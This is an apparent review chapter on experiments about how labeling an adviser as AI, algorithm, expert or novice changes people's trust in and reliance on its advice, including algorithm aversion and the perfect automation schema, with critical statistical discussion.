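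Dafoe and colleagues take their main example from political science. They asked 3,080 Americans about attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and described the country as either a democracy or not a democracy. Then they ran what they call placebo tests, asking about features that the label should not have affected, such as the country's religion, wealth and oil reserves ten years earlier. With the basic description, the groups' answers differed significantly on all ten features. People who read "democracy" were more likely to picture a rich, mostly white and Christian country that was allied with the United States. Dafoe and colleagues explain this by supposing that people know roughly which features go together in the real world and update their beliefs accordingly.

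A source label can also change what people believe about the adviser, such as how accurate it is. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the experiment. A hospital that wants to know what will happen if it prints "AI" at the top of its reports can use a simple label experiment, which measures the label's total effect, including the effect of those beliefs. A psychologist who wants to know whether people defer to machines *as machines*, apart from any belief about their accuracy, needs to hold those beliefs fixed.

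The usual remedy is to tell everyone that the sources are equally accurate, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did. Dafoe and colleagues tested a similar remedy by specifying the country's alliances, trade and military strength. These details reduced the differences in beliefs about alliances, trade and closely related matters such as joint military exercises, but almost never removed them. Large differences remained in beliefs about religion, wealth, race, region and oil. If the same holds for advice, stating the sources' accuracy would reduce differences in beliefs about accuracy and closely related qualities, but people could still infer other qualities from the label.

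| Belief about the source | What a statement of equal accuracy leaves open |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether people believe the figure, and whether they think it applies to the case in front of them |
| Expertise | What information the source can use |
| Objectivity | Whether the source's errors favor one side |
| Independence | Whether the source errs on the same questions as the person |
| Effort | How much work went into the advice |
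| Intention | Whether anyone gains if the person follows it |
| Accountability | Who takes the blame if it is wrong |

Beliefs about what information a source can use can make people treat two pieces of advice from the same source differently. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* describes experts who evaluated investments with advice from an AI. They thought that a sound recommendation to invest required tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, and that the AI couldn't use it well. The AI's recommendations to invest had no significant effect on their evaluations. Instead, the experts responded by examining the tacit criteria more closely themselves, and they often disagreed with the AI. They doubted only its recommendations to invest, so a single accuracy figure for the AI wouldn't have prevented this asymmetry. The researchers didn't find the same asymmetry with human advice.

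A source label may also change whom people hold accountable for a mistake, apart from how accurate they think the advice is. *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book based on experiments with 5,904 people, reports that delegating work to AI tends to shift responsibility up the chain of command, so people may expect their superiors to take more of the blame for an AI's mistake.

Telling people that two sources are equally accurate can also create new differences between them. Dafoe and colleagues point out that fixing one feature can strengthen inferences about another. Suppose people think that programs usually read X-rays better than doctors do. If they then hear that a program and a doctor are both right 80% of the time, they may conclude that the program is worse than most programs or that the doctor is better than most doctors.

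Dafoe and colleagues had more success when they gave people a reason to think that chance had determined the feature being studied. In their scenario, a gunman shot at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president survived and the country stayed democratic, and in the other the president died and the army took over. Beliefs about most background features then differed much less between the groups. An advice experiment could use the same idea and say that a program and a radiologist both read every X-ray and that a coin toss decided which report the physician received. Participants would then have no reason to suppose that the hospital gives its easy cases to the program. But they could still hold different beliefs about programs and radiologists, because a coin toss can't make a program resemble a person in other respects. Dafoe and colleagues describe a similar difficulty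 with race, since it's hard to imagine a process that would assign race at random and change nothing else.

The practical alternative is to measure the beliefs by asking participants after the task how accurate, careful and impartial each source seemed and whether its mistakes would resemble their own. If the answers differ between the labels, any of those differences may explain the label effect. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed scenario-based survey experiments in political science and found that researchers showed some awareness of the problem in only 14% of them.

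### The wording of the machine label

The term used for a machine affects how people see it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, gave each of 397 people one of ten terms and asked what they associated with it. The choice of term explained 44% of the variance in how familiar the machine seemed and 18% in how capable it seemed. People considered "artificial intelligence", "computer" and "computer program" relatively capable, and "algorithm", "automated system" and "decision support system" less so. They also credited "artificial intelligence" with more human characteristics than most of the other terms, and thought computer programs easier to control.

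The same people rated how well the system would do compared with a human on 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The term made no significant difference to these ratings. Langer and colleagues suspect that asking for a comparison with humans leads people to treat every term as "not a human". If so, wording may matter less when each participant sees both a human and a machine label than when they see only one.

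In a second study, 622 people read about a decision that a manager or one of six kinds of system had made about an employee. Langer and colleagues took the scenarios from a study by Lee, who had used the word "algorithm". In one scenario, the system assigned maintenance work in a factory, and in the other, it evaluated a call-center worker from recordings. "Algorithm" and "sophisticated statistical model" received better ratings for fairness and trust than "artificial intelligence" did, even though people in the first study had thought AI more capable than either. A word can evidently raise one belief about a system and lower another. The ratings also depended on the task, since "sophisticated statistical model" was rated highest of the six machine terms when the system evaluated the worker and lowest when it assigned the maintenance.

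For the call-center evaluation, people trusted the manager more than the system under every term, as Lee had found. For the factory assignment, Lee had found no significant difference in trust between manager and algorithm. Langer and colleagues also found none when the system was called a "computer program" or "robot", but people trusted it significantly less than the manager under the other four terms. The researchers conclude that the choice of term could have decided whether their study supported Lee's result. But "algorithm", the term Lee used, was one of those four, so something other than wording must explain part of the discrepancy. Each of the 14 combinations of source and task also had only about 44 people, and in groups that small a difference can easily be significant for one term and fall just short for another by chance. Participants were also judging decisions about someone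 else and had no advice to follow or reject.

### The choice of human

In *Who is the Expert?*, Hou and Jung (2021) measured reliance directly and varied the descriptions of both the human and the machine adviser. They recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them questions with numerical answers, such as the length of a line or how many people in a hundred would prefer a given painting. After each answer, the participant saw a suggestion 6 to 9 points above or below it. Hou and Jung measured influence with the same ratio as the weight of advice.

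In the first experiment, the suggestions were labeled as coming from either an AI system or another Mechanical Turk worker, each described as having scored higher than most participants in an earlier experiment. People moved 57% of the way toward the AI's suggestions and 45% of the way toward the worker's. In the second experiment, the human source was described as a group of experts with years of experience in art education and creativity, and the machine as an algorithm that combined several workers' answers. People now moved 58% of the way toward the experts' suggestions and 45% toward the algorithm's. The preference reversed even though the suggestions were generated the same way in both experiments.

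Both descriptions had changed, so the reversal alone couldn't show which one mattered more. In a third experiment, Hou and Jung used six labels and gave each participant one human label and one machine label. They also asked how expert each source seemed, on a scale from 3 to 21.

| Label | Description | Weight of advice | Perceived expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | A group with years of experience | 0.69 | 17.2 |
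| AI | Scored higher than most participants | 0.61 | 16.5 |
| Computer | Picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.56 | 15.4 |
| Algorithm | Combined several workers' answers | 0.51 | 15.5 |
| Person | Picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.44 | 12.6 |
| Worker | Scored higher than most participants | 0.41 | 14.0 |

Averaged over all the labels, humans and machines had similar influence, at 0.52 and 0.56. Comparing only "AI" with "worker" would have shown algorithm appreciation, while comparing only "algorithm" with "expert" would have shown algorithm aversion. Influence differed by up to 0.28 among the three human labels but by only 0.10 among the three machine labels, so the choice of human label affected the result more than the choice of machine label in this experiment.

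The AI and the worker had the same description, but the AI had more influence and seemed more expert. Hou and Jung argue that identical descriptions don't make two sources equal, because each noun raises its own expectations and the same phrase can mean different things for a person and a program. They note that "a group of experts" sounds impressive, while "a group of algorithms" sounds hardly more impressive than one algorithm.

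In the first two experiments, the label effect disappeared once Hou and Jung controlled for perceived expertise. This fits the authority account well, but participants rated each source's expertise only after using its suggestions, so the ratings have the same weakness as the answers to Skitka's questionnaire. Hou and Jung also kept only 47 of 120, 36 of 120 and 129 of 408 participants in the three experiments, mostly excluding people who failed attention checks or moved their answers implausibly far. When they corrected for the number of comparisons in the third experiment, only the expert's lead over the two ordinary humans remained significant, so the exact order of the six labels is less well established than the reversal between the first two experiments.

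The formula for the best weight can illustrate the earlier point that the direction of a label effect depends on the comparator. Suppose someone's own errors have an SD of 20, and they expect an SD of 15 for a machine's errors, 20 for a peer's and 10 for an expert's. If the errors are unrelated, the best weights are 0.64 for the machine, 0.5 for the peer and 0.8 for the expert. The label effect is +0.14 when the comparator is a peer and −0.16 when it is an expert. The first result looks like algorithm appreciation and the second like algorithm aversion, even though the person's opinion of the machine is the same in both.

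Comparing a machine with an expert is a different experiment from comparing it with a peer. The first is relevant to a clinic that might replace a specialist's opinion with a program's, and the second to a website that could show either a computed rating or its users' average rating. A peer also differs from an expert in more than accuracy. People may expect a peer to make the same mistakes they do, to have spent little time on the answer and to bear no responsibility for it.

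Hou and Jung found that earlier studies reporting algorithm aversion had often compared the machine with a physician, a financial expert or a "very well qualified person", while studies reporting appreciation had mostly compared it with other participants. The pattern has exceptions. In one study, people preferred an ordinary human driver to an autonomous program. In another, people preferred the machine to a doctor, but the researchers had given the machine a success rate of 95% and the doctor one of 75%.

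Using several human labels in one experiment shows how much a result depends on which human label the machine label is compared with. Researchers can also vary expertise separately from whether the source is a machine by describing the machine as either an expert or a novice, as some have done in detection tasks.

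## Do people rely more on a detection aid called a machine, an expert or a novice?

In a detection task, a person decides whether a target is present, such as a soldier in a photograph or a knife in a suitcase. These tasks suit source-label experiments because every question has a right answer and the researchers control when the adviser errs. Experiments with them have led to two conflicting claims: that people expect too much of machines and turn away from them after an error, and that people trust human helpers more from the start.

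### Soldiers in camouflage

Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which students saw about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, for about three-quarters of a second each. About half the slides contained one soldier, who was sometimes easy to see and sometimes well hidden. The automated aid was a "contrast detector", which the researchers described as a computer routine that scanned each photograph for contrasts that might be a human being. It displayed "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. Students then took as long as they liked to give their own answer.

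In one experiment, students saw the detector's verdict before they answered and knew that the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group. Their error rate was 27% when the detector was wrong and 13% when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that students over-relied on the detector more than they under-relied on it.

The two rates show that the detector influenced the students, but not that it influenced them too much, since anyone who pays attention to an aid will tend to err more often when it is wrong. A student who copied every verdict of the 90% detector would err on 10% of the slides. A student who erred on 27% of slides when the detector was wrong and 13% when it was right would err on about 14% overall (0.1 × 27% + 0.9 × 13%), and would have done better to rely on the detector more. With the 60% detector, the same two rates give about 19% errors,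 against 40% for copying. These estimates are rough, since the rates average over the three groups and come from a measure based on confidence ratings. But students did not rely more on the more accurate detectors, so at least one group must have relied on its detector too much or too little.

In other experiments, students answered first and saw the detector's verdict afterward. At the end, the researchers offered them $0.50 in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials and let them choose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's. Even among students who had just learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers.

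Dzindolet and colleagues rightly interpret this as disuse, but choosing whose score to be paid for is different from deciding whether to believe a verdict about a photograph. Students also lost little money by choosing badly. A student who was right 80% of the time and turned down a detector that was right 90% of the time would lose 50 cents on average.

All these students had a machine aid. To learn what students thought of a human one, the researchers told some that they would see the contrast detector's verdicts and others that they would see the previous participant's. They warned both groups that the aid was not perfect. On average, students expected the detector to make 14.19 errors in the next 200 slides (93% correct) and the previous participant to make 46.17 (77% correct). Dzindolet and colleagues call this expectation a "bias toward automation". They distinguish it from automation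 bias, since a person can think highly of a machine and still check everything it reports.

### The perfect automation schema

In 2002, Dzindolet and three colleagues published three experiments comparing human and automated aids, with nearly 275 students. The students spoke more favorably of the automated aid, but when they performed the task they were more likely to disuse it than a human one, which is the opposite of what the authority account predicts.

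The reasons students gave for relying on themselves make this more puzzling. In one of the experiments with coupons, 44% of those with a human aid gave a moral reason, such as that earning a reward through their own work seemed fairer, compared with 17% of those with an automated aid. Qualms about profiting from another student's work should have made people avoid the human aid more than the automated one.

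Dzindolet's group explained the discrepancy by proposing that people have a "perfect automation schema", an expectation that machines will almost never make mistakes. Spain (2009) explains the reasoning in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*. Because people expect a machine to perform perfectly, they readily remember its errors, underestimate its reliability and stop using it. They expect humans to make mistakes, so a human aid's errors reduce their reliance on it less.

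High expectations alone can't produce this reversal. If each aid made 30 errors in 200 slides, the machine would have made twice as many as the students expected and the human about a third fewer. Students who counted both aids' errors equally would lower their estimate of the machine and raise their estimate of the human, both toward 85%, but the two estimates wouldn't cross. For the machine to end up below the human, people must give more weight to each of its errors than to a human's.

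They might do so if they thought that a machine either works or is broken. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A student thinks there is a 90% chance that the detector works, in which case it is right 99% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is faulty, in which case it is right 40% of the time. The student therefore expects it to be right 93% of the time, as the real students did. Then it makes an error:

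P(faulty | error) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.87

The student now thinks the detector is probably faulty and expects it to be right only 48% of the time. If the student assumes that the previous participant's accuracy is fixed at 77%, one error by that person doesn't change the estimate, so the student now expects the human to be more accurate than the detector. The student has reasoned correctly from a mistaken idea of how machines fail. By the same reasoning, trust should return quickly, because after three correct verdicts in a row the student would expect the detector to be right 81% of the time.

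The schema therefore combines two beliefs, that machines rarely err and that a machine that does err is no good. Someone could hold either without the other. Researchers have built questionnaires that measure the schema as a trait that varies between people, and *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* likewise divides it into two factors. In an experiment, high initial trust in a machine is evidence only of the first belief. To test the second, researchers need to compare how far trust falls after the same error under each label.

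### Expert and novice luggage screeners

In the soldier experiments, the human aid was another student, so the "machine" and "human" aids also differed in apparent skill. Madhavan (2005), in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, separated source from skill by describing both human and automated advisers as either experts or novices, which she called their "pedigree". The task simulated airport luggage screening. According to Spain, participants in the version that Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann published in 2007 judged 200 bags with advice that was right either 70% or 90% of the time.

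People relied more on the novice machine than on the novice human. The expert machine lost this advantage once it made errors, and people then followed it significantly less than they followed the expert human. Yet Madhavan found that people always reported more trust in the automated adviser than in the human one, so their ratings favored the machine more than their use of it did, as in the soldier experiments.

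When the automated adviser was right only 70% of the time, people at first complied more with the expert system than with the novice system. This difference faded as they learned how accurate the adviser was, and by the end of the session they complied more with the novice system. They also thought the expert system was less reliable, although both were right equally often. When the systems were right 90% of the time, people thought the expert system was more reliable. Spain infers that people forgave a novice system's errors more readily than an expert system's.

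This fits the perfect automation schema, the idea that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, except that the novice machine's errors did not shock people. A word in the description seems to raise or lower the expectation, so the schema is at most a default that people apply when they know little about a machine.

Low expectations can also reduce trust in a machine. In a later paper, *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Madhavan gives another reading of the 2007 results, in which people using a novice aid were probably *more* sensitive to its "easy" errors, such as missing a knife they had spotted themselves, because they already expected little of it. An error could plausibly shock people who expected perfection or confirm the suspicions of people who expected trouble. But a theory that allows both reactions doesn't predict which label will lose more trust unless it also specifies when each occurs.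 Task difficulty may be part of the answer, since Spain cites earlier work by Madhavan and others in which errors on tasks that people found easy damaged trust more than errors on hard ones.

Spain's own experiment varied only the described expertise of a machine. He asked 115 people to find enemy targets in simulated radar images with an imperfect automated aid, described as either an expert or a novice. The description affected how much they trusted the aid and followed its advice, particularly when the images were poor. People told that the aid was an expert also reported more targets that weren't there. Advice is harder to check when the images are poor, so people have more reason to rely on the aid's description.

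### Three experiments with a human expert

The soldier and luggage experiments date from the 1990s and 2000s. Between November 2020 and April 2021, psychologists in Berlin ran three online experiments to test whether the schema also applied to AI. They labeled the adviser as an AI based on deep neural networks, an established decision support system with a fixed algorithm, or an experienced colleague. They told all participants that the adviser was more than 90% reliable.

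The tasks were to decide on loans for fictional applicants, to estimate how much of a simulated X-ray was bright enough to suggest malignant tissue, and to use the share of orange dots in an image to estimate how much of a chemical container's contents was reactive. Participants made ten decisions. They studied each case for five seconds before they could see the recommendation, then gave a single answer. For half of the participants, the adviser made one blatant mistake on the seventh case, such as recommending a full loan for an applicant with no job and large debts. After the tenth case, participants rated how much they trusted the adviser on a scale from 0 to 100, and how far they agreed that it took responsibility for its actions on a scale from 1 to 7.

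| Rating | Human colleague | AI | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust: loans | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| Trust: X-rays | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Trust: chemical containers | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |
| Responsibility: loans | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Responsibility: X-rays | 5.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Responsibility: chemical containers | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

People trusted the human more than either machine in all three tasks, by 6 to 17 points. They also thought the human took more responsibility. The AI and the decision support system received similar ratings, so calling a machine "AI" made little difference here.

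In the loan experiment, people reported trusting the human about 8 points more than the AI, but they thought the two were about equally reliable and followed their recommendations about equally closely. The label had no significant effect on either measure. Their answers to the trust question must have reflected something besides expected accuracy. They may have trusted the human more because a colleague can answer for a bad loan and a program can't, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

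The preference also depended on the adviser's role. Participants said they would be more willing to be judged solely by the machines than by the human. For loans, average willingness on a seven-point scale was 3.7 for the AI, 3.9 for the decision support system and 2.8 for the human. The researchers suggest that people want an assessor to be unbiased. All three averages are below the midpoint of 4, so participants weren't keen on being judged by any of them.

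After the blatant mistake, people rated the adviser as less reliable. Trust fell clearly in the X-ray and container tasks. In the loan task the fall narrowly missed significance, with average trust of 77.7 with the mistake and 81.5 without it. Under the perfect automation schema, trust should fall more for the machines, but the researchers found no sign that people forgave the human more readily. The mistakes were easy to spot, which should have given the researchers a good chance of detecting such a difference.

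Three features of the design weaken this result as evidence against the schema. Everyone was told that the adviser was more than 90% reliable, so a machine had little room to start with a better reputation than a human. Participants also gave their ratings after three more correct recommendations, so trust in a machine could have fallen sharply and recovered by then. Finally, a difference in forgiveness is an interaction between the label and the mistake, and the groups may have been too small to detect it. Each combination had fewer than 50 people on average, although chance is a less likely explanation because none of the three experiments found a difference.

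The researchers also removed 77 of the 450 people who received a blatantly wrong recommendation, or about one in six, because they had followed it exactly and the researchers couldn't tell inattention from excessive trust. These people had made the clearest commission errors in the experiments, so whether more of them had worked with a machine or a human would be useful evidence about automation bias. Removing them also affects the results for behavior. In the loan task, people departed from the advice about 50% more when it included a mistake, but this doesn't show that they followed the later advice any less, because everyone who had exactly followed the wrong recommendation had been removed from that group.

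### Does the choice of human explain the reversal?

The previous participant in the soldier task was a novice, while the colleague in the Berlin experiments was experienced. The Berlin researchers suggested that this difference might explain why their results contradicted earlier ones. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) then tested this explanation by comparing an AI, a human expert and a human novice in the same X-ray task. Each participant had one adviser, whose advice was perfect at first, then included errors, then was perfect again.

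In their published summary, Rieger and colleagues report that participants rated the human expert highest for trust and perceived reliability, followed by the AI and then the human novice, but they do not report this order for behavior. The direction of the label effect on ratings therefore again depended on whether the AI was compared with an expert or a novice.

Trust and reliance both fell after the errors and recovered when the advice became perfect again. The researchers found no difference in how people forgave the three advisers. Because the study followed the same people through each phase, it was more likely to detect a temporary collapse of trust in the AI than the Berlin experiments with a single final questionnaire.

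The results can be set side by side:

| Experiments | Human source | More highly rated source | Use of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers (published in 2002) | Another student | Machine | Machine disused more |
| Luggage (Madhavan) | Novice | Machine | Novice machine used more |
| Luggage (Madhavan) | Expert | Machine | Expert machine used less after errors |
| Loans (Berlin) | Experienced colleague | Human | No significant difference |
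| X-rays (Rieger and colleagues) | Novice | Machine | Similar recovery after errors |
| X-rays (Rieger and colleagues) | Expert | Human | Similar recovery after errors |

Much of the disagreement about trust comes from which human the machine was compared with. Whenever the human was a novice or another student, people rated the machine higher. But Madhavan's participants also reported more trust in automation than in humans when the human was an expert, which the choice of human can't explain. Her automated adviser was called an expert too, whereas the Berlin AI was described as "innovative", and Hou and Jung's experiments showed that the machine's description can matter as well as the human's. Opinions of machines may also have changed between 2005 and 2020, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether they did. In a military route-planning task with both advisers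 present, *Who's the real expert here?* reports a bias toward the human that reversed only when the gap in pedigree was much larger.

In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues name the newer pattern and define it as lower trust in AI-based support agents than in human ones, with the same fall and recovery in trust after a failure. Their definition specifies human *experts*, which is essential because people in the X-ray experiment trusted the AI more than the novice. The trust results would also fit people who have always ranked machines somewhere between an amateur and a specialist, although the contrast between a "perfect" and an "imperfect" schema suggests that people's view of machines has reversed.

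The comparator explains less about reactions to errors. People in the latest X-ray experiment didn't punish the AI more than the novice, as they should have if the comparator were the whole explanation. People in the soldier experiments do seem to have done so. The number of errors may matter more. Over 200 trials of the luggage task, an adviser who was right 70% of the time made 60 errors and one who was right 90% of the time made 20, whereas the Berlin advisers made one. Participants in the luggage task therefore had many more chances to conclude that an "expert" machine didn't deserve the name, and the novice system overtook the expert one only late in the session. Spain also describes a warehouse experiment by Mayer in which people who had heard good things about an automated system depended on it more, but only through the first session. Labels may have most of their effect before people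 have much experience with an adviser, while it takes many errors to turn a good reputation into a liability.

### How large are these effects?

People also underuse good aids for reasons unrelated to the label. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people performed a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid, and the researchers compared their results with the best possible results from combining a person's own judgment with the aid's. People always fell short, and they did so by the most with the most reliable aid and on the hardest version of the task, when help was most useful. They lost substantial accuracy because they didn't increase their reliance enough as the aid improved or the task became harder.

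The best strategy is to ask for less evidence before reporting a target when the aid has reported one, and for more when it hasn't. A supplement to the study, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, gives an approximate formula for the sensitivity (*d′*) this strategy achieves:

Best aided *d′* = √(own *d′*² + aid's *d′*² − 0.3 × own *d′* × aid's *d′*)

A person with a *d′* of 1 is right about 69% of the time if targets appear on half the trials and the person favors neither answer. An aid with a *d′* of 2 is right 84% of the time, and the best the person can do with it is a *d′* of 2.1, or 85% correct. With an aid whose *d′* is 3, both the aid and the best combination are right about 93% of the time. So when an aid is much better than its user, the user can do little better than copy it. The people in these experiments seem unwilling to copy the aid that closely, and Bartlett and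 McCarley describe inefficient use of decision aids as common.

To compare a label effect with the accuracy lost through disuse, suppose a person is right 70% of the time, an aid is right 93% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the person accepts the aid's answer 40% of the time under one label and 50% under another, whether or not the aid is right. This would be a large label effect by the standards of most experiments, but it would raise the person's accuracy only from about 79% to 82%. Always accepting the aid's answer would raise it to 93%, so the better label recovers only about a sixth of that loss. In 1,000 decisions, it would prevent about 28 errors from rejecting good advice and cause about 5 from accepting bad advice.

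The Berlin participants showed the same reluctance when they estimated how reliable their advisers were. The advisers were right on nine or ten of the ten cases, but participants on average rated them about 85% reliable in the loan task, 77% in the X-ray task and 75% in the container task. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people simultaneous advice from a supposed human and an automated aid on X-ray images, and found high disuse of both.

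Even so, what people hear about an aid can change their behavior about as much as changing the aid itself. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Madhavan had 40 students search 400 luggage images for knives with an automated aid. Half learned how the aid worked and that its credibility wasn't yet established, while the others learned only that they would have an automated aid. The informed students agreed with 62% of its reports of a knife, and the others with 55%. Raising the aid's reliability from 70% to 90% increased agreement by a similar amount, from 57% to 65%. Madhavan treats the effect of the information as significant, but its *p*-value was 0.07, so it may have been due to chance. The effect was clearer for reports that no knife was present. When the aid was 70% reliable, informed students agreed with 74% of these reports and uninformed students with 63%.

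Madhavan concludes that the information led students to use the aid more appropriately. That is probably true when the aid reported that a bag was safe, but less clear when it raised an alarm. Only 20% of the images contained a knife, so if the 70%-accurate aid erred equally often on bags with and without knives, 90% of its all-clears were correct but only 37% of its alarms were. Students would usually have been right to accept more all-clears, but accepting more alarms would have meant stopping more harmless bags, unless they could tell from the image which alarms were false.

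## Does a mistake cost a machine more trust than it costs a person?

The perfect automation schema predicts that people will punish a machine's error more heavily than a person's, yet Rieger and colleagues found that people forgave an AI about as readily as they forgave human advisers. A proper test of the prediction needs four measurements: reliance before and after an error under the machine label, and before and after the same error under the human label. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two falls, which statisticians call a difference in differences:

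Extra machine fall = (machine before − machine after) − (human before − human after)

Comparing how much people rely on the two sources after a mistake isn't enough, because they may have relied on them differently from the start. Ideally, an experiment would also include groups that see no mistake, since reliance on a machine might drift during a session anyway.

Even when a machine clearly loses more trust than a person after the same mistake, the reason may be that trust in the machine started higher. Suppose people start with a weight of advice of 0.70 for a machine and 0.50 for a person. They see the same bad advice from each, which on its own would justify a weight of 0.30, and both groups move halfway to that figure. The weight falls to 0.50 for the machine and 0.40 for the person. The machine has lost twice as much (0.20 against 0.10), but both groups reacted to the error by the same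 rule, and people still follow the machine more.

As with the students' expectations in the soldier experiments, higher initial trust in the machine can't by itself make that trust end up lower than trust in the person. So it matters whether trust in the machine falls below trust in the person, as well as which falls faster.

### Betting on a model or a person

The best-known evidence comes from five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and used application data to predict how real students had ranked among their classmates. They could also use a statistical model built from the same data. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, another made 15 forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts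 or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, while seeing the human's forecasts did not significantly reduce bets on the human. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform.

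Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in algorithms more quickly than in humans "after seeing them make the same mistake". But the humans and the model did not make the same mistakes. The humans' average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task, and 90–97% larger in a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers. The larger errors make betting on the human look like a worse decision, but they don't show how people would have reacted to identical errors. In four of the five studies, the human forecaster was the participant, and people may have their own reasons for sticking with themselves. The effect also appeared in the last study, which had 354 people and was the only one to use another person's forecasts.

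Participants' expectations of each forecaster are a real example of the starting-point problem. The first two rows below come from the study that used another person's forecasts, and the last two from a study of 1,036 people who ranked states. The true percentages for the student task are inferred from the bonuses each forecaster would have earned.

| Expected performance | Had seen neither forecaster | Had seen only this one | True figure |
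|---|---|---|---|
| Model: student forecasts within 5 percentiles | 53% | 38% | 18% |
| Other person: student forecasts within 5 percentiles | 45% | 37% | 14% |
| Model: exact state ranks out of 50 | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| Participant: exact state ranks out of 50 | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

In the state task, expectations of the model fell by about 15 ranks and expectations of the human by about 8, but both halved. In the student task, expectations of the model fell more in both absolute and proportional terms, and the two ended up roughly level. Expectations of the model did not fall below those of the human in either task. The people who lost faith in the model were also becoming more realistic, since it was far less accurate than they had imagined.

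The mistake that cost them money came afterward, when they chose whether to bet on the model or the human. When people were equally confident in the two, most bet on the human. They generally chose the model only when they were clearly more confident in it, so losing that lead was enough for the model to lose their bets. An all-or-nothing choice can therefore exaggerate a modest change of opinion.

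### The same bad forecast under two labels

Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, came closer to the ideal test by giving both groups the same bad advice. According to Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, participants made 14 forecasts about hospital operations, such as the average length of a surgical procedure, and received advice from a computer or a person each time. The advice was good for five rounds and bad in the sixth. Participants then reduced their use of the computer's advice more than the person's.

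Since the advice was identical, the difference can't be due to the machine having made a worse mistake. It could still be partly due to people relying more on the machine at the start. Prahl and Van Swol did not find that people generally used human advice more than automated advice, so people may well have been using the computer's advice more before the sixth round.

A crossing does appear in *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020), in which 452 online workers forecast how many calls a call center would receive. Some practiced for eight rounds without an adviser. Others practiced with one, labeled either "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software", and saw its forecast error after each round. In the ninth round, which determined a bonus, everyone made a forecast, saw the adviser's and could then revise their own. The adviser's practice errors were identical under both labels,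 and either stayed at around 5–6% or shrank from 12% to 4.5%.

| Weight of advice in round nine | No experience of the adviser | Saw steady errors | Saw shrinking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction software | 74.6% | 39.9% | 63.6% |
| Industry expert | 58.0% | 64.2% | 54.9% |

With steady errors, the software lost 34.7 points and the expert gained 6.2, a difference of about 41 points. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 6 to 76 points. The software started ahead of the expert and ended behind, so its higher start can't fully explain the difference. After people had seen the steady errors, the 24-point gap between the labels narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

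The averages may also depend heavily on a few extreme answers. Berger and colleagues left weights below 0 and above 1 unchanged, and their standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.8, while the maximum for scores between 0 and 1 is 0.5. In a pretest, people's own forecasts were off by 5.5% on average, the same as the steady adviser's, so the advice must often have been close to the first estimate, which makes the ratio unstable.

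It's also unclear whether the people who turned away from the software were wrong to do so. The best weight to give an adviser as accurate as oneself is 50%. People who had seen the software's steady errors gave it about 10 points less than that, people who had never used it gave it about 25 points more, and people who had seen the expert's steady errors gave the expert 14 points more. If anything, people learned the right lesson from their experience with the software and the wrong one from their experience with the expert.

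People may lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same error because they expect the person to learn from it and the program to repeat it. Dietvorst's participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If a particular program does learn less from its mistakes than a person would, it would be reasonable to lose more trust in it.

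The condition with shrinking errors was meant to test this explanation. When the adviser visibly improved, the extra fall for the machine shrank to about 8 points. People relied on the improving software significantly more than on software with steady errors, even though the improving software had been less accurate on average over the eight rounds (6.3% error against 5.5%). This fits the idea that people worry about whether a machine can learn. But the improving adviser was also slightly more accurate in the last few rounds before the eighth, so people may have been responding to its recent record. If so, they should also have relied more on the human expert who improved, but they relied on that expert somewhat less than on the steady one.

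Whether the machine replaced a person may also matter. *Mortal Versus Machine* (Prahl, 2018), a dissertation that includes the hospital experiment, reports that people judged automated advisers more harshly than human ones after bad advice, especially when the automated adviser had replaced a human. In most label experiments the machine has no predecessor, though in a workplace it often would.

### Mistakes about people

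In the forecasting tasks, people lost a little money when the advice was wrong. Renier and colleagues studied mistakes that harmed someone else. They analyzed answers from 709 people who had read that either a human or an algorithm had wrongly turned down a man named John for a job or a mortgage. On five-point scales, readers found the algorithm's mistake less acceptable (2.59, against 2.81 for the human's) and forgave it less (2.47 against 2.75), but they also blamed the algorithm less (3.38 against 3.81).

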